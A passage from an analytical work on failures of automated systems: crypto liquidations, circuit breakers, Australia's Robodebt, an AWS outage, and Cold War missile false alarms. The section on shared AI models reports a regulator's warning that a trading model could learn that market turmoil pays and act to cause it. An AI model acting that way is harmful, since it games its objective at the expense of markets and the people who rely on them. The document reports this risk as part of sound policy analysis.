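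*Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) estimates *λ* from the public trading records of one exchange, Hyperliquid. The highest estimate for any stage of the crash was about 0.2, which would make total selling only a quarter larger than the initial selling. About 88 per cent of the forced sales that reached the market came in the first 30 minutes, so Garcia Seuma describes a sudden sweep through indebted positions, not a long chain reaction.

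One of his supporting calculations is weaker than it looks because it treats all the forced selling in the first half-hour as the initial shock, although some of those sales surely triggered others within that time. His main estimate avoids this problem but covers only one exchange, Hyperliquid. Prices on different exchanges move together, so a forced sale on Hyperliquid could set off sales elsewhere that lower Hyperliquid's prices again. Garcia Seuma acknowledges that he did not measure this effect. The low figure is good evidence that forced sales on Hyperliquid did not keep triggering more sales there without limit, but it does not show whether this happened across the whole market.

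Hyperliquid also kept most forced sales away from ordinary buyers. Its backstop, which takes over positions the exchange cannot sell in the normal way, absorbed 63 per cent of them. In the worst minute, it absorbed $576 million of the $641 million in forced sales.

When a backstop runs short, exchanges turn to auto-deleveraging, a rule that closes winning traders' positions to cover the losses of traders who cannot pay. Hyperliquid used it to close $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes, according to Chitra, and *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) shows that the closures were concentrated in five of those minutes. The rule keeps the exchange solvent, but it can hurt careful traders. Someone who owns a coin and bets against it to limit their risk may have the bet closed and be left holding the falling coin. Chitra calculates that Hyperliquid took between $45 million and $52 million more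 from winning traders than it needed to.

Binance, the largest crypto exchange, became overloaded during the crash, and some customers could not close their positions. Its prices diverged from those elsewhere, and several coins that customers used as collateral lost much of their value there. Binance later announced $283 million in compensation. No large company collapsed. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reported that crypto's volatility in 2025 had limited effects on the wider financial system, although links between the two are growing (FSB, 2026).

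### Limits before trading and halts during it

Crypto markets trade day and night, and FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* points out that they have no automatic halts. Stock markets have these halts, called circuit breakers, and limits that block a dangerous order before it reaches the exchange.

Since July 2011, the SEC's market access rule has required American brokers to block orders that look wrong or would exceed a preset amount of credit or capital. The rule already applied to Knight when its router failed. Knight's staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that the controls complied, but had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million in the first case the agency brought under the rule (SEC, 2013).

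Such limits stopped part of a mistaken order at Citigroup in May 2022. A trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion and let the rest through to an algorithm. It sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled, and Nordic share prices fell sharply for a few minutes. The trader had dismissed a pop-up with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible. Unlike the automatic block, the warnings depended on a person to act, and they stopped none of the order. British regulators fined Citigroup £62 million for the gaps in its controls.

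Circuit breakers date from the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index lost 22.6 per cent in a day. Some large investors had been following formulas that told them to sell more as prices fell, and an official inquiry found that this selling had made the fall worse. Supporters argue that a trading halt gives people time to check the news and bring in money. But investors who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it begins, which would make it more likely, a problem economists call the magnet effect. Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing (2024) showed in a mathematical model that a circuit breaker can increase volatility as prices approach the threshold, even when every investor behaves rationally.

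China's experience in January 2016 fits that prediction. Its new rules stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 per cent fall. On 4 January, the first day of the rules, the market hit both limits. On 7 January it hit both again within half an hour of opening, with a minute or two of trading between the two halts. Regulators scrapped the rules that night. The narrow gap between the thresholds had given investors a reason to sell as soon as trading resumed.

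American thresholds are further apart, at 7, 13 and 20 per cent. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the market reached the first threshold on four days and never reached the second. A working group of exchanges and trading firms reported in 2021 that the halts had calmed trading, and found little sign of a rush to sell as the limit approached. However, the group's members had helped to design the system, and nobody can observe what would have happened without it. The halts did not stop prices from falling, and on 16 March the index closed 12 per cent lower, as one would expect if the bad news was real.

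Halts can also cause trouble when they cover only part of a market. After the Flash Crash, American regulators introduced five-minute pauses for individual shares whose prices move too far. On 24 August 2015 exchanges imposed nearly 1,300 of these pauses, many in funds that hold shares. Dealers value these funds from the prices of the shares they hold. When some of those shares were paused, dealers could not tell what a fund was worth and stopped bidding for it, so its price fell until it was paused too. Lack of coordination between halts had also sent Accenture's price to one cent in 2010.

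On this evidence, circuit breakers work best when they apply everywhere at once and their thresholds are far enough apart that traders don't fear being locked in. They suit a fall caused by a temporary shortage of buyers. They cannot help with a fault like Knight's, which spent the firm's money without moving most prices enough to trigger a halt.

### Robodebt

Errors in a welfare system don't show up in a market price. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's government used an automated method, later known as Robodebt, to find people it had supposedly overpaid. Benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office often had only a total for the year or for a period of employment longer than a fortnight. Robodebt divided that total evenly across the fortnights and treated each share as the person's actual earnings for that fortnight.

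Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses their job and claims benefits for the second half. In a simplified version of the real rules, the full benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150.

| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| True earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Benefit paid | None claimed | A$550 |
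| Earnings assumed by averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due on the assumed earnings | None claimed | A$125 |
| Supposed overpayment per fortnight | None | A$425 |

The person reported everything correctly and owes nothing, but the calculation produces a debt of 13 × A$425, or A$5,525. The government often added a 10 per cent penalty. Averaging gives the right answer only for people with steady earnings. People usually claim benefits when they are earning less than normal, so averaging tends to overstate their earnings in the fortnights when they were paid benefits. More data would not have cancelled out this error, because it was nearly always in the same direction.

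For years before Robodebt, officials had compared tax and welfare records, but staff investigated discrepancies and could ask employers for details. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips several years old. If they did not reply or could not find the evidence, the averaged figure stood. Notices rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

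The Federal Court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people, an average of about A$4,000 each, and had collected about A$751 million of it. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. Its head, Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices, and was confident that there had been other such deaths.

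There was time to stop Robodebt, but those with the authority to do so had reasons to let it continue, and the people who saw the harm could not stop it. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging in this way did not fit the law. Recipients, journalists and tribunals pointed out the error from 2016 onwards. The Commission found that officials had concealed the legal problem and that ministers had failed to ask obvious questions. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019 and agreed in 2020 to repay the money. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

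### The Amazon outage of October 2025

On the night of 19 October 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest seller of cloud computing, lost some of its records in the domain name system (DNS), which computers use to find one another on the internet. DNS turns a name into a numerical address. AWS adds and removes machines far too often for people to update the addresses by hand. Instead, one program writes plans that list the current addresses, and a second program puts the plans into effect. AWS runs three copies of the second program so that the work can continue if one fails.

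AWS explained afterwards how two of the copies had collided in its data centres in northern Virginia:

1. One copy began to apply a plan, after checking that it was newer than the plan in force, and then became unusually slow.
2. A second copy applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones.
3. The slow copy finally wrote its plan over the newer one. Its check had been correct when it made it, but was now out of date.
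4. The second copy recognised this plan as old and deleted it, which removed every address for a database service called DynamoDB.

Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which process acts first. Both copies worked as their designers had intended, and AWS would not have had the problem with only one. The failure is a clear example of Perrow's claim that a backup can cause an accident. The deletion also left the records in a state that none of the copies could repair, and engineers restored the addresses by hand after about two and a half hours.

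Other AWS services relied on DynamoDB, including the one that starts new servers, where a backlog kept parts of the system faulty until the following afternoon. Banks, games, messaging apps and the British tax office all had trouble. The risk analysts CyberCube estimated that the missing address caused insured losses of between $38 million and $581 million, which is tiny compared with the economies affected. Most customers could do later in the week what they had failed to do that day. The FSB lists outages at critical points in the financial system among its concerns, and an outage that lasted longer or also destroyed data would be more serious.

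### Shared AI models and harm to a whole economy

AWS's customers failed together because they depended on the same supplier, and financial regulators fear that traders and lenders who rely on the same few AI models could too. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar models or data might build up similar positions and then sell together in a crisis. It also said that a trading model could learn that turmoil is profitable and act to cause it. The earlier finding that different language models often make the same mistakes gives some support to the first concern, though giving the same wrong answer in a test is very different from selling the same bond at the same moment. Researchers have begun to test the idea with simulated AI traders.

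It is hard to tell how much of this already happens. In October 2025 the FSB reported that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI in finance and lacked comparable data on who used which models. A 2024 survey by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found that three-quarters of financial firms used AI, but that only 2 per cent of the uses involved fully autonomous decisions. AI agents have improved a lot since then, so the 2 per cent figure is probably out of date. In October 2024 the International Monetary Fund argued that AI could make markets more efficient in normal times but quicker to collapse under stress, and advised exchanges to review their circuit breakers. In January 2026 a British parliamentary committee criticised the regulators for waiting to see what happened, and called for stress tests designed around AI.

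Regulators have described how AI trading could plausibly cause a crisis, but so far they have not identified one that it caused. In older cases, automated selling spread across markets in minutes, but there is no evidence from these cases that it did lasting damage to an economy. Even the crash of 1987 did not lead to a recession, partly because the American central bank promised to lend to banks and brokers that needed cash. In the 16 years after the Flash Crash, no failure of automated trading caused lasting economic harm on a national scale. By the rule of three, this record supports only the claim that such failures happen less than about once every five years on average. Even that estimate is uncertain because it assumes that markets stayed the same, and they have changed.

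The market failures were also relatively easy to reverse. The companies whose shares collapsed in 2010 were unchanged, so buyers had good reason to return once trading calmed down. A shared model that wrongly refused loans or cut benefits would give no signal like a price collapse, because its errors would look like ordinary decisions, spread over months and over people who mostly did not know one another. Robodebt made errors of this kind against more than 400,000 people, using only simple division.

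## False alarms in the American missile warning system

Officers who watch for nuclear missiles have minutes to recognise a false alarm, whereas officials had years to notice that Robodebt was producing false debts. American warning computers have repeatedly shown attacks that were not happening, and in every known case people recognised the error before anyone fired a weapon. Declassified records of these alarms show what the computers reported, how people found the mistake and what a fully automated system might have done.

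### Satellites, radars and four command posts

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), described the warning system in 1980. Infrared satellites would detect the heat of rocket engines shortly after launch, and radars would then pick up the missiles. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), with radars in Greenland, Alaska and England, scanned for land-based missiles from the Soviet Union. Newer radars called PAVE PAWS scanned for missiles from submarines off the east and west coasts, and another radar, PARCS, tracked land-based missiles near the end of their flight.

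The system checked satellite and radar warnings against each other, a principle known as dual phenomenology. A fire on the ground may look like a rocket engine to an infrared satellite, and falling space debris may look like a missile on radar, but a single event is unlikely to cause a false alarm in both.

The data went to the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. NORAD's computers analysed them and sent the results to three other command posts: the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and the Pentagon's alternate centre in Maryland. The satellites and PAVE PAWS also sent their data directly to the other three posts, so officers there could compare them with NORAD's results. Data from BMEWS and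 the other sensors reached these posts only through NORAD.

A land-based missile would take about 30 minutes to arrive. A submarine's missile could arrive much sooner and destroy the radars and command posts needed for a response. Officers therefore had to judge a warning quickly, and they did so in telephone conferences at three levels:

- In a missile display conference, duty officers at the four posts evaluated the data.
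- A threat assessment conference brought in senior officers, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and could start steps to help forces survive an attack.
- A missile attack conference would bring in the president.

Hart and Goldwater counted the conferences over 18 months.

| | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display conferences | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display conferences on possible threats | 78 | 69 |
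| Threat assessment conferences | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack conferences | 0 | 0 |

The routine calls came almost seven times a day, after the sensors changed or detected something real but harmless. Calls about a possible threat to North America came about every four days. Hart and Goldwater explained that the sensors had to be sensitive enough not to miss a launch, so the military accepted many false alarms and relied on officers to discard them. Officers sent only four of the 147 possible threats to the second level.

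Errors in the computers and communications equipment were a separate source of alarms. NORAD officials thought these happened two or three times a year but had kept no records of them before June 1980.

The count of four threat assessment conferences is probably right, although *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a review by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), lists a fifth, on 6 June 1980. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo written that day, records that officers kept the alarm from reaching that level. There had been earlier conferences, including a seven-minute call on 21 June 1978 caused by a computer mistake at PARCS, the third call of that year, according to Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*. William Odom was the military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser,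 and the Pentagon included him in these calls.

### Real objects mistaken for an attack

One of the earliest false alarms occurred in October 1960, when the new BMEWS radar at Thule in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and the system reported a missile attack. The National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that collects and publishes declassified documents, recounts the incident in *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

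A radar measures distance by timing an echo. An echo from a missile 4,800 kilometres away returns in about 0.03 seconds, but one from the moon takes about 2.6 seconds. By then the radar has sent out more pulses, and if the computer matches the late echo with a recent pulse, the moon appears to be a much closer object. Officers soon realised that the report was false. According to later accounts, they doubted it partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York for a United Nations meeting. Nothing in the Archive's account suggests that any forces moved. Engineers afterwards changed the system to reject echoes from the moon.

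The first of the four threat assessment conferences began at 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, after a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, reported a submarine-launched missile that would land about 150 nautical miles off the coast. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, described picking up the phone, hearing NORAD repeat that it had "high confidence in the system", and wondering how to use the remaining four or five minutes. The duty officer should technically have started a different conference, NUCFLASH, which would have brought in Brzezinski, the defence secretary and the country's top general. He considered it but held off because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

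Investigators did not agree on what the radar had detected. Hart and Goldwater blamed a rocket body about to fall out of orbit, and GAO repeated this. But two days after the alarm, Odom (1979) reported in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that further investigation had made a falling object look less probable, and that the radar's software should have been able to tell one from a missile. He thought the cause might never be known. The later reports may rest on better information, but they do not explain what changed. The radar was an old model whose development the Air Force's inspector general classed as a failure. The remedy was to replace it with a PAVE PAWS radar in California.

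The third conference, in March 1980, concerned real missiles, which Soviet submarines had fired during training near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan. Early in a flight, a computer can calculate only a range of places where the missile might land, known as a threat fan. One of these fans included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. According to Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, the conference lasted five minutes, until officers had established that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. By then SAC had changed its readiness, and the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war had begun to roll. Odom counted two missiles and Hart and Goldwater counted four, but he agreed that one track had caused the concern. The satellites had not malfunctioned, and there was little to repair, because any early estimate of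 where a missile will land includes places it will not hit.

### A simulated attack on live displays

On 9 November 1979, displays at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a huge Soviet attack. The heading of a later National Security Archive release gives the number of missiles as 1,400. Defence Secretary Harold Brown explained the alarm to Carter in a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). A test scenario had entered NORAD's live warning system, which automatically passed it on to the other command posts, as designed.

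The staff at NORAD could not immediately tell that the attack was false, so they began the procedures for a mass raid. But within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed that their direct data from the satellites and radars did not match the warning. Both systems were working normally. The satellites showed no launches, and the radars had detected none of the 200 or more submarine missiles on NORAD's display. Brown wrote that a threat assessment conference judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm.

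By then, ten fighters had taken off, as had the president's airborne command post, without him on board. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, but Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, states that bombers and missiles went on full alert. Smith's *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality*, an article from a military public affairs office, also contradicts Brown, saying that the command centres notified the president. Brown's version is more credible on the notification, because he was writing to the president less than two weeks later, and Carter would have known whether anyone had called him. Brown had a reason to be reassuring about the alert level, but he also had direct access to the commanders' reports.

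Accounts of what NORAD concluded contradict each other. The Archive's heading states that after eight minutes NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway". The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* states that NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that *no* attack was under way. The two versions are so similar that they probably come from the same NORAD record, with a "no" missing from one of them or from the record itself. The second version fits the other evidence better. NORAD officers told Senator Hart that December that they had thought the warning very probably false almost from the start, and if NORAD had still believed in the attack after eight minutes, it would have been disagreeing with a conference that had already dismissed it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* gives a figure of three minutes, which may refer to how long the test data were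 flowing, since the Foundation also puts that at three minutes.

NORAD had been testing software on its main computer system, and the simulated attack had somehow crossed to the live displays. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote to the Air Force's chief of staff that four months of tests had failed to reproduce the fault, and that a human error, a computer error or both could have caused it.

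NORAD had asked for a separate test computer, but its superiors had refused for lack of funds. After the alarm, it got a test centre outside the mountain, at a cost of $16 million according to GAO. Until the centre was ready, Brown relied on a rule that nobody could connect a test computer to the live system without warning everyone concerned. He assured Carter that this had made a repeat impossible.

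Test data entered the system as real twice more within four months. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes both cases. On 5 March 1980 a computer at a new PAVE PAWS radar confused a simulated target with a real one. The next day someone put a switch in the wrong position at a satellite ground station in Australia. A general was monitoring each test, and the organisers had notified all users of the second one 72 hours ahead. Officers recognised the errors at once and no forces moved. The new rule had not kept test data out, but it made the mistakes much easier to recognise because everyone was expecting a simulation.

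### A 46-cent chip

The first of the alarms that continued into June came on 28 May 1980, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, too briefly for anyone to act. Brown reported this alarm and what followed to Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), written on 7 June.

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and seconds later it showed 200. SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but within two minutes SAC's duty controller had ordered bomber and tanker crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The display cleared, and the crews shut the engines down but stayed on board. The display then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Twelve minutes after the first alarm, the Pentagon's display also began to show submarine-launched missiles, and shortly afterwards it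 showed 220 land-based missiles as having already landed.

Hart and Goldwater reported three reasons why officers at every post decided within minutes that the attack was false. The sensors had detected nothing. The numbers did not follow any pattern a real attack would produce. And the command posts were seeing different attacks, although they should all have been receiving the same information.

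The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But under the standing procedures, such a conference also signaled the Pacific Command to launch its airborne command post. The aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no attack, and it stayed up for hours. A step taken partly to end the alarm had set off another military movement, the kind of unplanned interaction that Perrow describes. SAC ended its alert 33 minutes after the first false display.

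NORAD then put its computers back into the same configuration to find the fault, and added software meant to catch it. On the afternoon of 6 June the false missiles appeared again. The new software did not identify the error immediately, and SAC's crews started their engines a second time. Because no separate test centre was yet in full operation, NORAD was looking for the fault on equipment still connected to the bomber force.

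Investigators traced the alarms to a single 46-cent integrated circuit in a device that turned NORAD's analysis into messages for the other posts. NORAD constantly sent test messages to check that the lines were open, using the same format as for a real attack but with zeros in place of the numbers of missiles. The faulty circuit changed some of the zeros to 2s at random, so 000 could become 002 or 200. A single wrong bit could turn a 0 into a 2, because 0 is 0000 in binary code and 2 is 0010. NORAD's own displays received their data by a different route and stayed blank, and nobody there could see what the other posts were receiving.

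A cheap circuit failed, and the failure produced a false attack warning because the message used to test the line had a space for missile numbers. An ordinary line test without that space would have produced only a garbled message. GAO therefore blamed the lack of checks on outgoing warnings as well as the circuit. Some doubt remained about the circuit, since Brown told Carter in July that NORAD had not been able to make it fail again.

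Most of the repairs changed the system's design. NORAD changed the line test to a format that could not be mistaken for a warning, and added software to compare each outgoing message with its source data. It also installed a display of outgoing messages and an alarm that sounded if a real warning went out. GAO adds that NORAD's commander now had to release every warning message.

SAC also changed its rules. Its controllers had been sending crews to their aircraft at any sign of an attack. *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper (Budura, 1980), records that SAC would in future wait until NORAD expressed confidence in the warning or the sensors' direct data supported it. Waiting made a needless alert less likely, but it also used up some of the few minutes bombers had to escape a real attack. Hart and Goldwater defended the original order to start engines as prudent for that reason.

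### An unsuitable computer system

All but one of the alarms caused by test data or faulty equipment in these months involved NORAD's new computer system, 427M. The system had 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions. GAO had been criticising it since 1978. In 1970 the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs had told NORAD to use a standard military computer that was not suited to processing data as they arrived. Programmers had to write more complicated software to make up for this, and NORAD had to postpone 49 of the functions it wanted. Eight contractors worked on the system under four separate Air Force offices. According to GAO, the Air Force accepted the deficient system in September 1979. The simulated attack appeared on its displays less than two months later.

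The two investigations disagreed about the remedy. Hart and Goldwater thought NORAD's equipment was out of date because it had to buy computers under the same slow rules that applied to payroll machines, and they wanted it exempted. GAO found no link between the purchasing rules and either the delays or the false alarms, and blamed divided management and the choice of computer. GAO's timeline supports its view, because NORAD completed the purchase in the normal 34 months and most of the delay came afterwards, while programmers tried to make the software work. GAO was also defending its own earlier reports, but the senators offered no comparable evidence.

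### The date of Brzezinski's night call

The best-known story about these alarms may be linked to the wrong alarm. Robert Gates, a former White House official who later ran the CIA, wrote in his memoirs that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski asked for confirmation, and Odom called back to report 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call the president, Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Brzezinski had not woken his wife because he believed everyone would be dead within half an hour.

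The National Security Archive dated the call to 9 November 1979 in its 2012 collection, because Gates blamed exercise tapes. Kimball's date of 3 June 1980 seems more likely. The June alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington, and the heading of the Archive's later release quotes Odom on that night's conference: "I Monitored the Call Last Night – Eerie". The figure of 2,200 also fits June, since the other false counts that month contained only 2s and 0s. Gates or Brzezinski may have misremembered the figure of 250, which doesn't fit this pattern, or mixed the two alarms together.

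The official account is less reassuring if the call came in June. According to Hart and Goldwater, every command post knew within minutes that night that the data were wrong, yet a senior adviser would have been preparing to tell the president about an all-out attack. Both could be true if the duty officers' doubts reached the White House more slowly than the missile counts did. In that case, an alarm that the command posts had contained still came within a minute of reaching the president.

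### What an automatic launch rule would have done

Whether these alarms would have set off an automatic system depends on where the system got its information and how much agreement between sensors it required. The table compares three simple rules. The first fires when NORAD's messages report an attack. The second reads the sensors directly and fires if one type of sensor reports an attack. The third fires only if satellites and radars both report an attack.

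| Alarm | Fires on NORAD's messages | Fires on one type of sensor | Fires on two types of sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Hebo, October 1979 | Yes, if one missile is enough | Yes, if one missile is enough | No |
| Simulated attack, November 1979 | Yes | No | No |
| Kuril launches, March 1980 | Only if a possible impact counts as an attack | Only if a possible impact counts as an attack | Only if a possible impact counts as an attack |
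| Faulty circuit, June 1980 | Yes | No | No |

A rule requiring a large attack would have excluded the first and third alarms, which involved a few missiles at most, but not those in November and June, when the displays showed hundreds or thousands. The small alarms came from sensors misreading real objects, and the large ones came from computers displaying attacks that did not exist. The rule would therefore have blocked the less convincing alarms and let through the most dangerous ones.

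Dual phenomenology, the use of two types of sensor, offers much better protection, provided the machine reads both before an error can enter the data. Smith writes that the November test included simulated messages from both satellites and radars. A rule that checked for agreement after the test data had entered would have found that the two sources agreed. Officers could recognize the simulation only because some data reached them without passing through NORAD's computers. Dual phenomenology would not settle a case like the Kuril launches, because a satellite and a radar can both correctly detect a missile that is not headed for the United States.

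Engineers could program some of the officers' reasoning. A missile that takes 30 minutes to arrive cannot land moments after it first appears, and two command posts should not see different attacks. The software had no such protection before June 1980, though the checks seem obvious in hindsight. The first attempt to add protection failed within days. The officers had not foreseen that a circuit would write 2s, but they could tell that what they saw made no sense.

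People could also decline to follow a procedure. At Mount Hebo, the duty officer was supposed to start a higher-level conference but chose to wait. Computers following the written rules would have escalated, so the official count of serious conferences is low partly because people used their discretion. Waiting could have been fatal if the missile had been real.

### How close the alarms came to war

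Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June 1980. The electronics had produced false information, but people had evaluated it correctly and prevented anything irreversible. Starting a bomber's engines was many steps away from sending it to attack, and senior civilian and military leaders controlled all those steps. Brown had drawn the same lesson from the November alarm, though by June he was calling the computer problem "very serious". The defence website Warrior Maven has cited the senators' findings to argue that talk of near misses is greatly exaggerated, since no alarm ever led to a missile attack conference.

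The senators were less comfortable about the risk of mishandling a real attack. They described an air of confusion after officers had decided that the June data were false, and asked whether the officers could have dealt with a real attack that followed the false data. Brown also worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real warning.

Scott Sagan, whose study of American nuclear forces was discussed earlier, thinks the official account is too optimistic. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argues that the same alarms could have been more dangerous if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time, or if relations had been so tense that officials expected an attack. He also objects that the military blamed a cheap circuit or a wrong tape and avoided asking why the system allowed such small errors to spread. Bruce Blair, a former missile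 launch officer who became a leading critic of American nuclear policy, argued that planners weakened an important safeguard in the late 1970s by giving the option of launching under attack a larger role in war plans, which left less time to wait for proof that an attack had begun.

The probability that a warning is real depends heavily on the political situation, as the rule for weighing evidence given earlier shows. Suppose a warning is 1,000 times as likely to appear if an attack is real as if it is not. In a calm week, an officer might put the chance of an attack at one in a million, and the warning would raise it to only about 0.1 per cent. If a crisis had already raised the chance to one in a hundred, the same warning would raise it to 91 per cent. Officers who sensibly dismissed an alarm in 1979 might have believed the same alarm during a crisis, with equally good reason.

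On 28 October 1962, at the end of the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile from Cuba that was about to hit Tampa, Florida. Sagan found that a test tape had been simulating such an attack just as a satellite came over the horizon. NORAD learned that the report was false when nothing exploded. The false alarm did not lead to a launch despite the crisis, but it concerned only one missile and left almost no time to react, so it is weak evidence of how leaders would respond to a warning of 1,400 missiles with 20 minutes to decide. It does support the concern in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) that separate errors may one day combine to make a false warning convincing.

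A further danger was that the Soviet Union might react to the American precautions. After reading press reports of the November alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The United States replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, thought the reply insulting, and wrote that false alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him. When journalists asked in 1980 whether an American alert could alarm Soviet duty officers and start a chain reaction, a defence official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. Soviet officers also faced serious false alarms, including one in 1983.

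The senators' conclusion is sound on the evidence for June 1980. Every command post had strong grounds to reject the data, and no commander proposed an attack. But the conclusion applies only to the alarms of 3 and 6 June. Sagan and Blair were asking what would happen over many years, in worse political conditions and with errors nobody had yet seen, and a good result in four alarms is weak evidence about that.

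### Gaps in the record

The detailed evidence comes mostly from 1978 to 1980, when the press reported leaks about the alarms and Congress investigated them. The National Security Archive could not say whether any serious alarms had happened between the Cuban crisis and the late 1970s. Even the documents on the 1979 and 1980 alarms reached the public slowly. The public did not learn of the May 1980 alarm for more than 30 years, and as of 2012 the Air Force had not released the full report on the November 1979 alarm. Most of the people who wrote the documents were explaining failures for which they or their colleagues were responsible.

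NORAD published yearly counts of its conferences up to 1984 and then stopped. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, testimony given to Congress in September 1985, reported that the false alarms continued. The command centre still had no uninterruptible power supply, which GAO had been recommending for years. In 1986, according to The IT Law Wiki's summary of its report, GAO found that NORAD and the other three command posts still did not process and display warning data identically. A disagreement between displays had helped officers recognise a false alarm in June 1980, but such a disagreement would be a less useful clue if the displays often differed for other reasons.

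Blair wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures had continued after 1980 without leading to alerts. The repairs may have worked, or officers may have become better at dismissing errors. Telling which would require the yearly counts and causes of the alarms, and the government has published neither for the decades since 1984. Any estimate of the current system's false alarm rate therefore has to start from figures about computers that NORAD replaced long ago.

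## Soviet and Russian false alarms and the Perimeter system

Historians can now read many of the memos that American officials wrote within days of their false alarms, but almost no such papers exist for Soviet alarms. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) relies mostly on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. Pavel Podvig, who runs a research project on Russia's nuclear forces, is fairly confident that these sources cover the most serious incidents. But few of the details can be checked against documents, so their reliability depends heavily on the person recounting them.

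### The alarm of September 1983

The Soviet Union put its first early-warning satellites, called Oko ("Eye"), into service in late 1982. Soviet radars could not detect a missile until it rose above the horizon, which left perhaps 15 minutes to respond. The satellites were supposed to extend this to about 30 minutes, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000).

Unlike American satellites, which looked down at the ground, Oko satellites looked sideways at the edge of the Earth, where a rocket's flame would stand out against black space. Soviet engineers chose this angle to prevent false alarms, since sunlight reflected from clouds and snow would pass through a long stretch of air that would absorb much of it. But clouds can reflect sunlight like mirrors at a shallow angle.

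Forden and colleagues calculated that shortly after midnight, Moscow time, on 26 September 1983, a line from the satellite on watch through Malmstrom Air Force Base, a missile base in Montana, would have pointed at the Sun. High clouds over the base, above most of the air that would have absorbed the sunlight, could have reflected it straight into the satellite's sensors. This is a later reconstruction, but it fits the findings of a Soviet commission, which reportedly concluded at the time that the software had misread the signal in difficult light.

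Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command that night at Serpukhov-15, the satellite control centre south of Moscow. He was an engineer who normally worked on the system's software. Nearly everything known about his actions comes from Petrov himself. *The Dead Hand* (Hoffman, 2010) gives the fullest account, drawing on interviews with him.

At about 12:15 a panel lit up with the word "LAUNCH", and the computer rated the report as highly reliable. Petrov ordered a check of the equipment, which would take ten minutes. Operators watching through the satellite's telescope could see no rocket. Before the check finished, he telephoned his superiors and reported a false alarm. Two minutes after the first alarm, the computer began to report more launches, five in all. The panel changed to "MISSILE ATTACK", and the computer automatically sent a warning up the chain of command. Petrov again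 reported a false alarm.

Petrov had been taught that an American attack would be massive, so an attack with only five missiles made no sense to him. He also knew that his superiors had rushed the satellites into service despite known faults. Of the first 13 test satellites, only seven had worked for more than 100 days. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he said the alert also seemed suspiciously strong, because it had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks. He put the odds that it was real at 50–50, and felt sure it was false only after 23 minutes passed without an explosion.

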